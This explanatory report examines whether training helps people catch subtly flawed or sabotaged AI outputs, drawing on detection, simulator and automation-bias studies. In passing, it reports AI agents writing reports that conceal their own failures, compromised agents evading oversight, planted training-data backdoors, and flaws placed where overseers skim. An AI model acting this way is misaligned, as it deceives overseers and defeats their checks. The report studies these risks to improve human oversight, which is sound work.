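# Does training help people catch subtly flawed or sabotaged AI outputs?

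## What overseers are asked to catch, and how success is measured

An overseer is a person who checks the output of an AI system or an older automated aid and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Some errors are easy to catch because the output is garbled or absurd, but others look just like good work. The British Post Office used a faulty accounting system whose figures led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement. The shortfalls it invented looked the same in the accounts as real theft. The system contained no AI, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) counts the affair as a notable case of the problem. People went on accepting the figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, and found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

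This tendency to accept what an automated aid reports instead of checking it against other information is called automation bias. Putting a person in charge of checking does not remove it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned in a briefing on automated decisions that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. An obvious next step is to train that person. Whether training works depends on how many more bad outputs people catch afterwards, how many good ones they now wrongly reject, and how long any gain lasts.

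### Honest mistakes and sabotage

The Post Office's false figures were an honest mistake, in the sense that neither the system nor anyone behind it was trying to get them past a checker. Most AI errors are probably honest mistakes too, but they can still be hard to see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents (AI systems that write and run software over many steps) tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a piece of software. This assumption lets through every silent defect, meaning a flaw that causes no failed test, warning or other visible sign.

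Sabotage differs in that someone chose the flaw and its location so that the overseer would miss it. The saboteur may be an outsider. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers who tamper with a model's training data to plant a hidden weakness, and others who embed imperceptible patterns in its inputs to make it misclassify them. It adds that a powerful AI agent compromised by attackers might itself try to evade oversight. Some cases fall between accident and sabotage. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents that wrote reports concealing their own failures. The original failure may have been accidental, but the report steers the overseer away from it.

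Suppose an overseer reads four fifths of every document closely and skims the rest. If honest mistakes are spread evenly through the text, about 80% of them will fall in the part read closely. A saboteur who knows which fifth the overseer skims will put every flaw there, and the overseer may catch none of them. Training has the same weakness. A course built from an AI system's past mistakes shows people where that system tends to make them, which should help as long as the pattern continues. But a saboteur who knows what the course covers can put flaws where it doesn't teach people to look.

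Researchers have few examples of real sabotage to study, so they usually work with planted errors, which are flaws that they or trainers insert on purpose to test or teach a checker. The difficulty of finding these errors depends on which flaws the researchers picked and how hard they tried to hide them, so a catch rate of 60% means little without that information.

### Missing a problem, and following bad advice

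Errors also differ in what the overseer does wrong. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the aid did not report it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, did not step in. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but none of them warned him about the trailer. In a commission error, the overseer follows wrong advice from the aid. The Post Office prosecutions were commission errors because people acted on false figures from the system.

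The same job can produce both omission and commission errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hospital where an AI tool reads CT scans of the head, highlights regions that may be bleeding and gives a probability for each scan. The radiologist makes an omission error by passing a scan that shows a bleed when the tool highlighted nothing, and a commission error by ordering treatment for healthy tissue that the tool highlighted. To avoid commission errors, the radiologist only has to look closely at what the tool marked. Avoiding omission errors takes far longer, because the radiologist has to search everything the tool left unmarked. A study that plants only false highlights therefore can't measure how well radiologists catch bleeds that the tool missed.

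### Four measures

An overseer's catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that they flag or correct, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Neither rate is much use alone, because an overseer could reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting everything or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick a signal out of noise, combines the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Under this theory, every output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. Flawed outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some sound outputs seem more suspicious than some flawed ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between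 the two averages. It measures how well a person tells flawed outputs from sound ones, regardless of how readily they flag outputs. The criterion is how strong the impression must be before the person flags an output.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models did the overseeing, gives the reason for keeping the two apart. A judge's accuracy can change because the judge sees the difference better, or because the judge has become more suspicious, and a single accuracy score cannot show which. This is just as true of people. The formula for sensitivity is:

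d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a proportion p of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Likewise, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer flags flawed and sound outputs equally often, which is no better than chance. The criterion, c, is the negative of the average of the same two z values. A lower c means that the overseer flags outputs more readily.

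### A course that seems to work

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are flawed, so the base rate (the share of outputs that are flawed) is 2%. Before training, the overseer catches 50% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs. After training, the overseer catches 70% of the flaws but wrongly flags 15% of the sound outputs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
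| Flaws caught, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| False alarms, of 980 | 49 (5%) | 147 (15%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| Criterion, c | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 9% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 94.1% | 84.7% |

The overseer has become no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, even though a training provider could truthfully advertise a catch rate up from 50% to 70%. Sensitivity fell slightly, but with only 20 flawed outputs a change that small is noise. The catch rate rose because the overseer lowered the criterion for flagging an output. Someone with the old sensitivity of 1.64 who lowered the criterion until they flagged 15% of sound outputs would catch about 73% of the flaws, slightly more than the trained overseer does. Asking the overseer to flag more outputs could have achieved as much as the course did. If the catch rate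 had risen to 70% while the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, d′ would have been about 2.17, which would have reflected real learning.

More suspicion is sometimes worthwhile. The four extra catches came with 98 extra false alarms, or about 25 per catch. A hospital may accept that if a false alarm means a second look at a scan and a miss means an untreated bleed. It may not if the second look takes a specialist half an hour, or if staff stop taking flags seriously once ten out of eleven turn out to be wrong. Either way, the hospital should know that the extra catches come from a change of criterion, which takes no effort to teach.

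Plain accuracy is a poor guide, as the last row of the table shows. An overseer who approved all 1,000 outputs would be right 98% of the time, more often than the overseer in the table, both before and after training. Accuracy also depends on how many flaws the researchers put in. If they tested the same overseer on 1,000 outputs of which 500 were flawed, a convenient mix for an experiment, and the two rates stayed the same, training would raise accuracy from 72.5% to 77.5%, even though it lowers accuracy at work, where only 2% of outputs are flawed.

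The formula for sensitivity, d′, assumes that participants' impressions of sound work and flawed work are equally spread out. When they aren't, d′ can change slightly even if only the criterion has moved. The formula also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those values, so researchers have to adjust the score of a participant who never raised a false alarm. Small differences in d′ are therefore unreliable, but these limits don't justify going back to the catch rate alone.

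### What training might change

There are broadly three ways to try to make an overseer better. Instruction tells people that the system makes mistakes, what those mistakes look like, or how to check for them. Incentives give people a reason to look, such as pay for each flaw found or knowing they may have to justify a decision. With practice on planted errors, people try to find flaws and are then shown what they missed.

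Any of these might change the overseer's skill, the effort they spend on checking, or their general suspicion. A radiologist gains skill by learning what kind of bleed the tool tends to miss. Without learning anything new, the radiologist could put in more effort by reading the whole scan before looking at the tool's score. Or they could become more suspicious and send more scans for a second opinion, without reading any of them differently. Gaube and colleagues also list knowledge, skills and motivation separately among the human factors in oversight. Ditz and colleagues, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), distinguish knowing enough about the system from having the self-control and intentions to do the job properly. They note that fatigue or poor working conditions can undo these.

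Instruction may not raise skill, incentives may not raise effort, and practice may not do either. A lesson whose main message is that AI is often wrong may only make people more suspicious. Practice sessions with many planted errors can teach people that errors are common, which may not be true at work. A bonus for every flaw caught, with no penalty for false alarms, pays the most to an overseer who flags everything.

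Greater suspicion lowers the criterion but leaves d′ unchanged. Skill and effort both raise d′, so researchers have to tell them apart by checking how long people spent on each output, whether they opened the source document, and whether the gain survives when everyone gets the same few minutes. The distinction matters because a more skilled overseer may work as fast as before, while extra effort takes time on every output, including sound ones, and helps only as long as the person keeps it up.

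### What a study has to include

To show that training worked, a study first needs an untrained comparison group, preferably randomly assigned. People often do better on a second test because they have already taken the first, and they try harder when they know they are being watched. A group that takes both tests without the training shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Ideally, this group spends the same time on the same material, so that the training is the only difference.

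The test must also include sound items. If every item is flawed, there is no false alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated, and a participant who flags everything gets a perfect score. Such a study can show that people flag more items after training, but not that they have become better at telling flawed items from sound ones.

A quiz straight after the lesson tests people while the warning is fresh in their minds, but an overseer may do the job for years. Measuring retention, the part of the gain that remains after a delay, requires retesting both the trained group and the comparison group weeks or months later.

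A result is more useful if the study also tests transfer, by including kinds of flaws that the training did not cover, and has enough flawed items. Without a test of transfer, high scores may show only that people remember the examples, which would help little against a saboteur. The number of flawed items matters because an overseer who catches 10 flaws out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Researchers therefore plant many more flaws than real work contains. This makes the estimates more precise but the task less realistic, because people search less well when errors are rare, as evidence from airport screening shows.

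### The legal duty to train overseers

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The systems must be supplied in a form that enables overseers to notice malfunctions, override the output and stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the company supplying the system is responsible for enabling this awareness, while the organisation using it is responsible for finding competent people. Neither article specifies a catch rate, a test or a number of training hours. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left both articles unchanged, as the full list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's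 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, but postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation also softened Article 4, which covers staff who work with any AI system. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Technical standards might in time spell out what adequate oversight involves, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, only one standard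 for high-risk systems had appeared, and it deals with quality management.

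## Short experiments on telling AI-written text from human text

European law will soon require organisations to use trained overseers, but nobody has to show that the training works. One inexpensive way to study the question is to teach people to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. Researchers know who wrote each passage and can include as many human-written ones as they like, so they can measure both the catch rate (the share of AI-written passages that people call AI-written) and the false alarm rate (the share of human-written passages that people call AI-written). This is a fair test of how fast people can learn to see a difference that most of them miss at first, although it differs from an overseer's job because an overseer already knows where the output came from.

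### Three brief lessons

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) first tested people with no training, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words from stories, local news or recipes, and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. When the machine passages came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, people were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

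Another 1,170 people took one of three lessons before doing the same task. The first was written instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. The second was three practice passages, and after each guess people saw the right answer and a short explanation. The third used the same passages but put each one beside a passage from the other source for comparison.

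| Lesson | AI passages caught | Human passages wrongly called AI | Right overall | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 50% | 39% | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | 50% | 45% | 53% | 53% |

These are averages over the three kinds of text. The false alarm rates can be calculated from the other published figures if GPT-3 wrote half the passages.

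Only the examples improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and even that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The examples and the comparison lesson both raised the share of AI passages people caught from 36% to 50%. But the comparison lesson also led people to mislabel ten more of every hundred human passages as AI-written, so mostly it made them more suspicious of every passage. People's ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, measured by d′, rose from about 0 to 0.13 with the comparison lesson and to about 0.27 with the examples, which is still very low.

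The examples raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. The share of "definitely" answers rose by 15 percentage points, and the share of right answers rose by five. In a sample of the reasons people gave, remarks about content doubled from 25% to 50%, while remarks about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Content was a more sensible thing to focus on, but people's accuracy improved only slightly. One weakness is that the untrained group took the test in an earlier round, so people were not assigned to training purely at random.

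### The Pennsylvania game

Three passages may be too few to learn from. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, gave people much more practice by turning the task into a game. The player sees the human-written opening of a news article, story, recipe or presidential speech, and then one more sentence at a time, up to ten in all. In most rounds, a language model wrote the text from some point on, and the player has to stop at its first sentence. Stopping there earns five points, and each sentence late loses a point, down to zero. Stopping too early earns nothing. The game then reveals who wrote each sentence.

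The players were 241 students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. They picked the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% for guessing. One group received the same extra credit for half an hour of play regardless of score, and they did not improve with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). The other group earned credit in proportion to their points and had a detailed guide to the mistakes language models make. Their scores rose with practice (a correlation of 0.42).

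Dugan and colleagues conclude that people can improve "given proper incentives". That may be true, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the incentive from that of the guide, because the same students got both. Those students also played about three times as many rounds each, 148 on average against 46, and the groups were two sections of the course rather than a random split. In the exit survey, having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer did, but students who read guides may also be the ones who try harder. Over all rounds, the group with the incentive and the guide scored only slightly higher, averaging 2.13 points against 1.97.

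Linking credit to points also led some students to exploit the scoring. Late guesses earn more on average than early ones, and these students noticed that they could collect points without reading by answering "all human" every time. Dugan and colleagues excluded 3,694 answers that fitted patterns like this, from 61 of the 241 players. If an employer paid overseers by a score, some would probably study the scoring rule instead of the outputs.

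### An answer after every guess

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička et al., 2025) tested whether feedback helps people tell AI-written text from human text. In the experiment, 255 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI system, and said which was which. One randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the other got no feedback until the end. The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.5%. Only the group with feedback improved during the experiment.

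Using pairs makes this result easier to interpret than Clark and colleagues'. Every pair contains exactly one AI text, so people can't score better by becoming more suspicious, and the gap of nearly ten points must come from a difference in sensitivity. For a choice between two texts, d′ is √2 times the z value of the share of correct answers, which gives about 0.55 with feedback and 0.20 without. The 65% average with feedback includes the early pairs, before feedback had time to work, so people in that group were probably somewhat more accurate by the end.

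Even so, they got about one pair in three wrong, and an overseer at work rarely has a human version to compare with the AI one. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people recognised ChatGPT's answers more easily when they saw a human answer next to them. It also describes teachers of English as a second language who improved from 61% to 67% after a little exposure and some self-training, a modest gain of about the same size.

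Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting misconceptions. Participants expected AI texts to resemble official or scientific prose, and they assumed the more readable text was human. The first belief sometimes helped, but it misled them whenever a person had written stiffly. With feedback, they learned how far to trust these assumptions. Clark and colleagues had found similar misconceptions four years earlier, such as the belief that a machine would make grammar mistakes or could not write about wanting to be home with one's family.

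Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most sure. Feedback largely removed this problem, which could matter more to an overseer than the ten-point difference in accuracy. Overseers can't check everything twice, so they tend to pass the outputs they feel sure about and ask for help with the rest. If they make the most errors when they feel most sure, they will ask for help with the wrong outputs.

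### People who write with language models

This training looks weak next to the results of a later experiment. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written, were written by a human or an AI, and gave them no training or feedback. Five of the readers often used language models for writing and editing, and their majority vote was wrong on one article.

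Four other readers, who either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The articles were several times longer than Clark and colleagues' passages, but length alone did not help these four readers.

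Russell and colleagues selected their five experts for accuracy, so the experts' results may not show that long use teaches what short training can't. The first expert came from a pilot with five readers, in which one person, who edited AI-written text every day, was nearly perfect. The team then recruited ten more frequent users with professional experience of writing or editing. Each had to judge at least four of five difficult articles correctly, and five of the ten failed. The other five judged the full set of 60 articles, and the four who scored at least 90% stayed. Most of the recruited frequent users therefore did not qualify as experts, and for those who did, the first 60 articles were part of the selection test.

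The other 240 articles are a fairer test because the experts had qualified before judging them. The table gives the average result for a single expert and the result of a vote by all five.

| Source of the AI articles | Caught by the average expert | Human articles wrongly flagged | Articles the majority misjudged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (entrance exam) | 93% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 |
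| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the experts' clues | 74% | 7% | 0 |

Over the last four rows, the average expert caught roughly 85% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones, a d′ of about 2.6. That is far better than any result from the short lessons, but much worse than one mistake in 300, and most organisations will not have five overseers reading every output.

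Whether use produced the skill is a separate question. Someone who edits a model's drafts knows which sentences the model wrote, and so gets labelled examples, rather like Milička and colleagues' feedback group but over months. Someone who only reads a lot online doesn't get the labels. This would fit with Chein and colleagues' (2024) finding, summarised in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), that seeing more mixed human and AI content online did not make people better at telling them apart. It might also explain why Milička and colleagues found that the time participants had previously spent with AI made almost no difference.

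But the same evidence fits selection nearly as well. In Chein and colleagues' study, the one strong predictor of success was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Good editors may already have been able to recognise stale prose before they used ChatGPT. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to months of editing with a language model and measuring their skill before and after, which Russell and colleagues did not set out to do. In Russell and colleagues' study, a test on 60 articles identified people who mostly went on to do well on 240 new ones, so an organisation that needs this skill may do better by testing applicants than by giving everyone a short course.

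### Cues that stop working

Just over half of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, including words such as "testament" and "crucial" that language models overuse. Others mentioned sentences built on "not only … but also", examples that always came in threes, quotations that all sounded alike, and cheerful endings that summed everything up. One expert noticed the names of people in the articles, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah.

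That last clue didn't work on o1-pro, a newer model that OpenAI released during the study, because it preferred the names of real people. One expert caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The other four experts still caught 95% on average, so the lower figure in the table is due to one person.

For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to write down their clues, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. The expert who had relied on slang now caught none of the articles. The other four still caught about 93% on average, partly because they noticed new signs, such as frequent use of titles like "Dr." and "Prof.". This is a mild version of a saboteur who knows what the training course covers, and the overseers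 did better than one might have feared. But the test used only one prompt and one model, and Russell and colleagues say that researchers have not explored evasion enough.

The cues were different again in the Pennsylvania game, where most of the machine text came from GPT-2, a model from 2019. The most reliable signs were irrelevant sentences, contradictions and lapses of common sense, such as a recipe that used cream when the ingredients listed none. Bad grammar was the least reliable. In the university's announcement of the study (Fischler, 2023), Dugan said that the errors "will continue to evolve" and people would need to keep training themselves.

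Later work on automatic detection reached similar conclusions. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that many proposed signs of AI-written text depend on the model or type of text. Measures of lexical richness (how varied the vocabulary is) varied less across models and text types, but a person can't easily judge them by eye. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters did well at spotting survey answers produced with a language model. The paper attributes much of this success to respondents who made no effort to hide that they had used one.

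### What newer studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated the lessons, the game or the feedback experiment with models released in 2026. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) still sums up the effect of training with the figure of about 55%, which dates from GPT-3. Untrained people have also done poorly in recent tests. In a German study included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

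*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who rated human and machine writing almost identically. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake". The paper attributes the decline to fatigue. If so, long practice sessions could make people more suspicious rather than better at telling the texts apart. But participants judged about two texts each on average, so the evidence for the decline must come from the few people who judged many texts.

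The most relevant new training experiment, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), used images rather than text. Analysts working for the US government judged whether images were real or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson in which an expert pointed out patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). Most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. So the analysts raised fewer false alarms, the opposite of what happened in Clark and colleagues' trained groups, even though almost all the images in the lesson were fakes. Because each analyst was compared with their own earlier score, some of the improvement may have come from taking the test a second time.

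None of these teams seems to have retested people weeks later to see whether they had kept what they learned. The closest evidence comes from a related skill, judging whether news is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting gain in that skill in a month-long study.

### Recognising the author and finding the mistake

An overseer who can recognise AI writing perfectly still doesn't know whether an output is right. The overseer reviews only AI-written outputs, and a stylistic clue such as the word "testament" is as likely to appear in a sound output as in a flawed one. Stylistic clues also recur throughout a text, so a reader who misses one will soon meet another. But a wrong dose or a false citation may occupy a single line, and the reader has to check that line against something outside the text to find the error.

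As models improve, training in recognising AI text has less and less to do with checking whether the text is correct. People could recognise GPT-2's text by its mistakes, so a player who caught the missing cream had both found an error and identified the author. Text from newer models was recognisable mostly by its style. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their experts made little use of it.

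Knowing that a machine wrote a text may still make people more careful, but that care can easily be just suspicion. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which warnings that a text might be AI-written lowered people's trust without significantly improving their ability to tell whether it was. The paper argues that teaching people to detect AI-written text may not be enough unless they also learn to evaluate the content.

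The findings that carry over are mostly about how people learn rather than what they learn. People start out confident in wrong ideas about how machines fail, but they can correct some of them quickly if they find out after each judgement whether they were right. This feedback is easy to provide when the question is who wrote a text. But an overseer who approves a flawed report may not find out for months, if ever, and one who rejects a sound report may not find out either. Giving overseers immediate feedback would therefore require test outputs whose flaws the trainer already knows, which in practice mostly means planted errors.

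## Simulator experiments: being told that automation fails, and seeing it fail

From the 1990s onwards, psychologists tested people in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where an automated aid flagged problems and recommended responses. The researchers chose in advance when the aid would fail, and other instruments showed the true state of the system. This is closer to an overseer's job than guessing who wrote a text, because people have to decide whether to act on the aid's advice and can look up evidence that would prove it wrong. The simulators also allow a direct comparison between warning people that an aid can fail and letting them experience it failing, which is called failure exposure.

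### Warned, and following the aid anyway

In the first experiment in Skitka's *Automation* (1998), a report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

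| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Handled correctly, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Handled correctly, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events on the same screen. The aid therefore caused those omission errors, rather than general inattention. It still did more good than harm overall, so training should aim to keep the gain in the third row while removing the errors in the first two.

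The students had taken in the warning. Afterwards they estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events and given the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. Yet on average they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map (correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). A lesson that mainly taught that automation can be wrong would have told these students something they already believed.

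### Three ways to instruct people

Skitka's second experiment tested stronger instructions on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Over four flights, the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students were told that the aid was good but not perfect. The training after that came in three versions.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
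|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people over-rely on aids, which two kinds of error follow, and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Explaining automation bias to students cut commission errors by about a third compared with the standard training, and it worked significantly better than just ordering them to check. But students who got the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The order to check made no statistically significant difference. Neither did the word "Verify", which half the students saw beside every instruction from the aid. That prompt is similar to the notices under today's chatbots that ask users to check important information.

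According to the figures in the NASA report, this training reduced only commission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and no instruction, reminder or partner changed that significantly. Published abstracts disagree about which kind of error fell, but the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in an aviation psychology journal matches the report's figures.

A likely reason is that a wrong instruction comes as a message, and seeing it reminds students of the lesson, so they look at the gauge. An unannounced event produces no message, so students can catch it only by watching the gauges constantly while steering, even when nothing seems wrong. The explanation told them to do this, but they apparently found it easier to change how they responded to a message than how they spent the time between messages.

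Skitka does not report how often the trained students ignored correct instructions, so their sensitivity, d′, is unknown. That matters less here than in the text-detection experiments, because a suspicious student could glance at a gauge that was never wrong, while someone suspicious of a passage of prose usually has nothing equivalent to check.

Working in pairs did not help with either kind of error. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped to watch for events and did multiplication problems in between. Skitka had considered that a partner might make people try harder, or might make them slacken because someone else was also responsible. Neither idea fits the result particularly well, and the co-pilots may have been too busy with the multiplication. Still, an organisation that adds a second reviewer to catch AI errors shouldn't assume that two people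 will catch more errors than one person would.

Experience of flying doesn't seem to cure automation bias. Students in a laboratory may not care much about a simulated aircraft, but Skitka's report mentions a companion experiment in which automation bias remained a problem for airline-style crews of two pilots. That experiment had no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped. *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001) tested both the explanation of automation bias and the display prompt on professional crews, and the Berlin researchers discussed next cite it as evidence that the problem is persistent and hard to avoid. In a separate simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

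### Seeing the aid fail

A group around the psychologist Dietrich Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried exposing people to automation failures instead. Their simulator models a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in range. Sometimes a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and an aid displays a diagnosis and steps for dealing with the fault. The operator can test the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Because nobody can see a reading without clicking on it, the log records exactly what each person checked before accepting the diagnosis.

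Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. In a four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On a second day, they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of the students got only this warning, and their aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, the aid failed to report two of the ten. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter reviewed their results with them after each 20-minute unit so that none of them could overlook the aid's misses.

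Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid reported and diagnosed the first nine correctly. It missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned | Warned, and saw the aid miss two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18.2% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |
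| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages for the first missed fault fit 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. The groups are tiny, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. It also matches the students' earlier behavior, since those who had seen the aid miss faults opened about a third more readings during quiet periods. Two missed alarms in training seem to have greatly reduced omission errors, which Skitka's instructions had not done.

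By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned were doing almost as well as the others. They had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Training is still useful because it is meant to make the first failure happen where it does no harm. But people can learn from a failure only if they find out about it. In the simulator they do, because an unnoticed fault sooner or later pushes the oxygen or pressure far out of range, but they may never find out about a silent defect.

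### Which failure people have practised

The last row of the table matters most for anyone designing a course. Seeing the aid miss faults had no measurable effect on how the students handled a false diagnosis. About three quarters accepted it, split almost evenly between the two groups. Before that, neither group had checked the aid's diagnoses thoroughly, and both had opened on average about 60% of the readings that would have tested them.

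Finding "nothing measurable" is weak evidence on its own, because each group had only about a dozen people and a gap in commission errors would have had to be nearly 50 percentage points wide to reach statistical significance. The finding is more believable because an earlier Berlin experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. The failures in its training were false diagnoses, and students who had experienced them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But they did not look at the system any more often when the aid was silent, although Bahner and colleagues describe this part of the result as exploratory.

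So people who have seen an aid miss problems watch for missed problems, and people who have seen it give wrong diagnoses check its diagnoses. Learning from one kind of failure transfers poorly to another, even between two functions of one device. Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, since people who distrust only the function that failed can keep using the one that works. They also point out that a course therefore has to include a failure of every function that matters.

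A later experiment with 45 people tested both kinds of exposure. Each person trained for three and a half hours with an aid that never failed, one that missed faults, or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, as in Berlin. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. Training had left the groups with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

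If these results carry over to the radiologists with the CT tool, practice on false highlights would make them check the areas the tool marks more carefully, but not necessarily the rest of the scan.

### One earlier failure

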